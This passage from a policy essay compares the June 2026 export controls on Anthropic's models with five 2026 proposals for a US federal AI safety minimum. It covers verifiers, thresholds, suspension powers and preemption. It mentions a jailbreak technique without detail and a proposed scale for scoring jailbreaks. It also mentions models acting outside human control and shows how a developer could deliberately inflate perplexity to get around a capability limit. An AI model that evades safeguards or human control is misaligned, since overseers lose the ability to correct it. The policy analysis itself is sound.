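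Anthropic had reason to suspect that the order was retaliation. The Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk" in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. But officials also restricted OpenAI within two weeks, and the jailbreak report came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The evidence doesn't show that the order was retaliation, but published criteria would have made it easier to tell.

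### What discretion buys

The main advantage of deciding without published criteria is speed. Commerce stopped access to Fable within hours, whereas the NRC took eight years to turn its response to Fukushima into general regulations. Officials can also respond to an ability that nobody anticipated when writing the rules, which matters more for AI than for reactors. But fast action doesn't require secret criteria, since the NRC issued urgent orders within a year of the accident under a published rule that told plant owners when it could do so.

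Keeping the test itself secret is easier to justify. If developers knew the questions, they could train their models to do well on them, as Chinese companies can with their own question banks. A detailed list of dangerous abilities might also help an adversary. Neither reason applies to the definition of "state-of-the-art", the steps of a review or the grounds for blocking a model.

Export controls let Commerce act quickly but imprecisely. Commerce could restrict access by foreigners but could not target only the technique that concerned it, so people using Fable for ordinary work also lost access. Rozenshtein notes that controls on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

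The lack of a public record may be the most lasting problem. Anyone can read why NRC commissioners rejected mandatory accident guidelines in 2015 and check whether their confidence was justified. But officials published no account of what they learned during GPT-5.6's twelve days of limited release, so a later regulator can't tell whether the delay prevented any harm, or whether 30 days would be too long or too short.

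### The tests and the route of appeal

The order's classified test covers cyber abilities. The order does not require a similar test for help with biological weapons or for loss of control, although the framework's reference to national security risks could include these risks. Kessler told the House committee that CAISI is responsible for risk assessment at Commerce, not the export control bureau that issues the letters.

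Anthropic is drafting a public scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each technique on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. An agreed scale would give officials and developers specific points to debate, but the government would still have to choose the score at which it acts.

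A company that wants to challenge an export order has few options. It can apply for a license or negotiate, as Anthropic did. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual federal requirements for public rulemaking and judicial review, according to the statute on govinfo. The June order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. Kessler said "is informed" letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications, so a company can't count on another agency to catch a mistake.

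One customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 and asked a judge to throw out the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued that using a model over the internet is not an export under the law. The exemption may leave room for a claim that an agency exceeded its powers, but Commerce lifted the controls a week after the suit, before a ruling could help the company much.

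In 1991 ACUS, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, recommended repealing a similar exemption in the previous export law, calling it unnecessary. It accepted that courts would need to limit the burden on foreign policy and national security, but thought ordinary judicial review could be adapted to do that. Congress kept an exemption when it rewrote the law in 2018. Anthropic is now circulating a draft bill that would let only a federal judge suspend a model.

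## Proposals for a federal AI safety minimum in the United States

When the Commerce Department cut off access to Anthropic's models in June, no federal law set a safety level that the models had to meet. Five proposals from 2026 address that gap, but none is law.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives, is the only one of these proposals that lawmakers have introduced as a bill. Anthropic has shown lawmakers its own draft bill, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. ARI, the advocacy group that criticized SB 53, published a blueprint in August, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), the legal scholars Winter and Bullock argue that the government should build up its ability to regulate now and hold back most binding rules until it knows which ones it needs. On November 30, OpenAI's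 leaders proposed that AI companies agree on limits to their models' capabilities.

| Proposal | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Topics for safety frameworks, and a test of benefits against risk | How demanding the minimum is | A new official at Commerce, within limits set by Congress |
| ARI's blueprint | Five dangers to cover, and safety levels that can't fall | The levels themselves | A federal regulator |
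| Anthropic's draft bill | Testing, outside evaluation, and the harm that justifies blocking a model | Which safeguards are good enough | Not covered in press reports |
| *Radical Optionality* | Reporting duties, and more government staff and funding | Nearly all safety requirements | Agencies, under flexible rules |
| OpenAI's proposal | The principle of capability limits | The final yardstick, and what counts as an adequate safeguard | The companies that agree to it |

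Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined AI bill in December. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a rewritten FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

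### Who would write the minimum

Like the state laws, the FRONTIER Act would require certain AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The requirement would apply to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. But the bill would also give a new regulator, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, power over what the frameworks contain. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks and would have to review those requirements at least once a year.

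The bill lists topics that these requirements must cover, such as risk thresholds, outside assessment and protection of model weights, but the Under Secretary decides how demanding the requirements are. A weak rule might only require a developer to describe its tests, while a strong one might specify which tests to run and which results require action. A developer can't know how much room the bill would leave above the minimum until the Under Secretary has written the rules.

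ARI would give the regulator less freedom to set a weak minimum. Every framework would have to cover five dangers: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, AI that automates AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models that act outside human control. The regulator could add dangers to this list but not remove any. A developer would also have to explain why its tests are sufficient and state which results will lead it to act.

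Anthropic's draft would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators routinely review the models. Press accounts mention a level of harm at which the government could block a model, but no minimum standard for safeguards against that harm.

Winter and Bullock want developers to start by publishing some information and reporting more sensitive information to a federal agency, with auditors added later. The burden could be very small. They estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed, and the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. They would spend far more public money, because hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years. They argue that if AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even a program with a 95% chance of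 achieving nothing could be worth its cost.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act adds a test for "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each must hire a verifier licensed by the Under Secretary to judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The bill sets the same casualty and damage thresholds for a catastrophe as California's law.

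Suppose a model is expected to bring $30 billion in benefits and has a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is

0.02 × $1,000 billion = $20 billion

so the model passes by $10 billion. A safeguard costing $100 million would halve the chance of a disaster and prevent $10 billion of expected harm, but the developer can pass without it. If a less useful model posed the same danger and brought only $15 billion in benefits, its developer would have to get the chance of disaster below 1.5%.

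The test therefore requires less safety from a more useful model, and a developer can pass it without adopting a cheap and very effective safeguard. The nuclear backfit rule avoids this problem by comparing the benefit and cost of each added measure. The result also depends heavily on uncertain estimates. If the true chance of disaster were 4% instead of 2%, the expected harm would be $40 billion and the model would fail, but nobody has the data to tell those two probabilities apart.

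The test is still an improvement on SB 53, which doesn't require a developer's safeguards to be adequate. A verifier would apply the test using methods that the Under Secretary had approved, so the developer couldn't simply pick convenient numbers. Weighing benefits also makes sense for a model that finds software flaws, since such a model helps defenders as well as attackers. But none of this justifies ignoring a $100 million safeguard that prevents $10 billion of harm. The Under Secretary could partly fix the problem by including such safeguards in the minimum requirements for frameworks.

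As introduced, the bill is also vague about what happens to a developer that fails. The verifier recommends corrective action, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do. The bill doesn't directly penalize a developer for rejecting the recommendation, although the Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Trahan's rewrite would let federal officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

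### Thresholds that only rise and floors that never fall

The Under Secretary could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not lower them below the levels in the bill. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds every two years and take account of more efficient training, which is usually a reason to lower the computing threshold. Only Congress could set that threshold below the bill's level, so dangerous models trained more efficiently could escape the law, as they can in California.

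Winter and Bullock describe how quickly a fixed threshold can become a problem. SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model whose base model had apparently cost less than $6 million for its final training run. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the full cost was higher. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models the law covers and update the definition regularly, though they accept that a fixed threshold reassures startups. The one-way rule in the FRONTIER Act also reassures startups, but it allows the agency only to shrink the law's coverage.

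Under ARI's blueprint, the regulator would review its standards on a fixed cycle and could never lower the level of safety they provide. If one developer showed that a stronger measure was feasible, the regulator could require more of all developers in the next cycle.

The blueprint allows the regulator to relax *technical standards*, such as a rule requiring a particular filter, as long as the public's safety margin doesn't shrink. Suppose the standards require two filters on a model's answers. Each misses 10% of dangerous requests, and their errors are independent, so

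0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

get through both. A developer then invents a single filter that misses only 0.5%. The regulator could drop the requirement for two filters, but it could not let more than 1% through. This deals well with safeguards that prove unnecessary, because the law would protect the result and let the method change.

This approach works less well if the measurement was wrong. Suppose the regulator tightens the limit to 0.5% because a new filter appears to achieve it, and attackers then find a trick that gets 3% of requests past the filter. Every developer using the filter now breaks the standard, including the one that invented it. The blueprint has no procedure for correcting a limit that the regulator set on mistaken evidence. Rising capability is also a problem. As a model's answers become more useful to attackers, letting 1% of requests through becomes more dangerous, so the regulator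 would have to keep tightening the limit to preserve the public's margin of safety.

The obvious objection to ARI's plan is the ratchet effect, in which companies hold back on safeguards because they expect the regulator to make them mandatory. ARI replies that the regulator would use independent judgment rather than copy the leading company's practices. Government examiners would also inspect developers continuously, which would make it hard for a company to hide a safeguard it already uses. But examiners can't find a safeguard that a company decided not to develop. The stronger defense is that the new requirement would also apply to the company's rivals.

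### Verifiers with expiring methods

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's license if technology makes its methods obsolete. License applicants must also explain how they will keep their methods up to date. These rules are an unusual form of adaptive certification because they force verifiers to keep up with new models without requiring a new license for each one. A verifier must report at least every six months, and within seven days if it decides an earlier favorable finding no longer holds.

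The bill gives the Under Secretary no criteria for deciding when a method has become obsolete. It also gives no grace period to a developer whose verifier loses its license, although failing to retain a licensed verifier can cost the developer $1 million a day. An official might hesitate to revoke a license if few other verifiers were available. The duty to hire a verifier begins only a year after the Under Secretary licenses one that can take on a client, so if none qualified, nobody would apply the test of benefits against risk.

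Verifiers would face conflicting pressures. A verifier could lose its license if a model it approved turned out to be inadequate, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This gives the verifier a reason to recommend too many fixes. But the developer chooses its verifier, and people harmed by a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

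ARI objects to this kind of immunity and doubts that a healthy market for verifiers exists yet. Under its plan, government examiners would do all the checking at first. Private verifiers might later help check whether developers follow their frameworks, but only the government would judge whether a framework is good enough. Developers would pay the verifiers through a fund that the regulator controls.

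This would be more independent, but it would require examiners the government doesn't have. Winter and Bullock note that private companies can pay many times a government salary, and that Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much funding as its US counterpart receives. ARI's blueprint would therefore depend on the hiring that Winter and Bullock want the government to start now.

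### Limits on capability

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The agreement would not bind developers that didn't join it.

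OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity* as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage and gives the next four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplied together, these give 1/256, and the perplexity is

256^(1/4) = 4

as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower number means better prediction. Regulators could compute it for almost any language model, and unlike a set of puzzles it doesn't stop being useful once models have solved everything.

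Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Such training, or adding tools, can make a model much better at its work without making it better at predicting text.

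A developer could also make its score worse on purpose. If it halved the probability that the model gave to every word and spread the remainder evenly over the whole vocabulary, the perplexity in the example would rise from 4 to almost 8. The model would still rank the same word first at every step, so it could be just as capable. An inspector with full access to the model could catch this. Reinforcement learning would be harder to address because it is an ordinary part of training.

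Kaplan's criticism of perplexity is persuasive, but it does not refute the idea of limits. Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. Companies could combine perplexity with tests of dangerous tasks, though they would have to agree on how much each test counts and update the tests as models improve.

### Who could stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after a preliminary finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would first get a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. This provisional order could last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing inside the Commerce Department but, except on constitutional grounds, no court could review the order until the Secretary made it final. A final order would last 90 days,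 and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

The June export controls lasted 18 days, so an order under the bill could keep a model offline more than twice as long before a judge reviewed the decision. Anthropic would have been better off in other ways, because the order would have had to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, though they could probably still use export controls if they cited a lesser or different danger.

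ARI's proposal would let officials act immediately but require them to go to court within 72 hours. For the June 12 order, that deadline would have fallen on June 15. An order would stay in force while the court considered it, up to a fixed time limit, and the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

Anthropic's draft would require a court order before the government could block a model. According to The Business Times, the model would have to pose an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of human control. A judge might take too long if a company was about to release a model's weights, though courts can issue emergency orders within hours. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the rule after the June order, but a judge would have made the government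 produce more than the verbal evidence Anthropic complained about. ARI's version seems the better compromise, because it allows immediate action and still puts the evidence before a judge within days.

Winter and Bullock deliberately left out broader emergency powers. They worry that officials would use them to punish political enemies, and cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example. But a government that lacks suitable powers when it discovers a serious danger may stretch unsuitable ones, as Commerce arguably did in June, two months after the essay appeared. Winter and Bullock would answer that a better-informed government can respond less harshly, and that it can acquire stronger powers once the need is clear. The June episode supports their warning about unprepared governments, but it also suggests that officials won't wait for Congress to prepare them.

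### Replacing a good safeguard with a better one

Suppose a developer adopts an output filter stronger than the law requires and commits to using it in its safety framework. Six months later, its researchers learn that monitoring activity inside the model stops more attacks, so the developer wants to replace the filter with this monitoring.

| Proposal | May it switch? | Who must agree? | How long does it take? |
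|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, unless the filter has become a requirement | Nobody in advance | It can switch the same day and publish its reasons within 30 days |
| ARI's blueprint | Probably, if the monitor is at least as safe | The regulator, if its standards now require the filter | Possibly a full review cycle, of unstated length |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No restriction reported | No approval reported | No waiting period reported |
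| *Radical Optionality* | Yes | Nobody | At once, with no stated deadline for reporting it |
| OpenAI's proposal | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would amend its framework and make the change. If the change was significant, the developer would have to publish a justification within 30 days, as in California. A very large developer's verifier might object, but only after the change had been made. The developer might also have to publish a new report on the model if the Under Secretary's rules treated the new safeguard as a substantial modification.

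The answer changes if the Under Secretary has made the filter compulsory. That is unlikely within six months, because the Under Secretary must first publish a proposed rule and take comments. But the same procedure would slow the filter's removal. The bill requires a yearly review but sets no deadline for finishing a change, and it has no waiver for a developer with something better. Until the rule changed, the developer could run both the filter and the monitor, at extra cost.

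ARI's blueprint doesn't state whether a developer needs approval to amend its framework, but it does say that developers should not be able to revise their commitments at will. The regulator would therefore probably want evidence that the monitor was at least as good as the filter. If examiners disputed this, further development or deployment would halt under the blueprint until the dispute was resolved. A sensible developer would keep the filter running until the examiners were satisfied, even if that made the model slower or more expensive.

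No reported provision of Anthropic's draft would prevent the switch. Independent evaluators would presumably notice it at their next review. The government could ask a court to intervene only if the switch created an imminent risk of mass harm.

Winter and Bullock propose requiring no safeguards for now, so the developer could switch immediately and report what it had done. They suggest that any later regulation give companies broad discretion over how to reduce risk, which would also allow the switch.

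OpenAI's outline requires a company to show adequate safeguards before its models pass a limit. It doesn't specify whether replacing a safeguard between limits would require a new demonstration, or who would have to accept it.

The fastest procedures also make it easiest for a developer to replace a safeguard for a bad reason. The FRONTIER Act and the state laws share this weakness, although under the Act the replacement would still have to meet the federal minimum. ARI's rule makes replacing a safeguard for a bad reason much harder, but it also delays good changes. A regulator could reduce the delay by letting the developer switch as soon as an examiner confirmed that the new safeguard did at least as well on an agreed test.

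### Federal preemption of state laws

Congress can override, or *preempt*, state laws on a subject. A federal AI minimum could be a ceiling, which bars states from requiring more, or a floor, which lets them require more.

The first attempts to override state AI laws came before any federal minimum existed to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. An executive order that December created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules could preempt laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission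 has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, released in June, would have blocked for three years any state laws on how developers build AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). ARI's president, Brad Carson, called restricting states "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

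The July bill is narrower, but its preemption clause would not expire. The clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risks. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect children and enforce laws that apply to everyone. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets.

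The federal bill would be stronger than those laws in some respects. Unlike the three states' laws, it would count theft of a model's weights or loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, so the government would learn about more near misses. State attorneys general could also sue to enforce the federal requirements.

But the bill would leave gaps. California requires a safety framework from a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI over three years. The federal bill would not require one, because the company has spent less than $1 billion, and it would stop California from requiring one. Preemption would also apparently begin as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. During that time, no government might be able to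 enforce a framework requirement.

The main argument for a ceiling is that 50 different sets of rules would be expensive to follow. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act promise a uniform national standard in place of differing state rules (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate is weak evidence about frontier safety laws, because they cover only a few developers and largely match one another.

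Winter and Bullock accept that Congress will eventually need to preempt some state laws. They want it to settle the federal approach to a problem first, then displace only state laws on that problem. Congress passed just 27 laws in 2023, so a mistaken preemption could last for years. The FRONTIER Act mostly follows their advice, because it sets federal rules in the three areas where it preempts state law. But the Under Secretary could still write weak minimum requirements, and no state could then make up for them.

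Trahan's November rewrite would make the federal standard a minimum instead of a maximum, so more protective state laws would survive. Someone would have to decide which laws are more protective, which would be hard if, for example, a state required two audits a year by an auditor the developer picks and federal law required one by an auditor the government picks. ARI proposes comparing the laws one requirement at a time. Meeting a federal requirement would satisfy a state one only if the federal one covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. This narrows the question, but courts would still have to decide close cases.

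A federal floor would also let states remove the room that a federal regulator had left above its minimum. The regulator might keep an extra safeguard voluntary so that developers could change it later, and California could then make it compulsory. A ceiling would prevent that, but it would also stop states from correcting a federal minimum that was too low. ARI's plan limits the damage from a bad choice by ending the whole federal system after nine years unless Congress renews it.

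Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so the bargain may change in January. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for frontier safety rules, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under a Republican president (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Rebecca Kern, a reporter at The Capitol Forum, said Democrats could hold out for stronger safeguards instead of accepting this year's concessions, according to Broadband Breakfast. One Democrat, Pramila Jayapal, wants something much closer to a license. Under her proposal, AI companies would need a federal charter that they renewed every ten years, and Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more.
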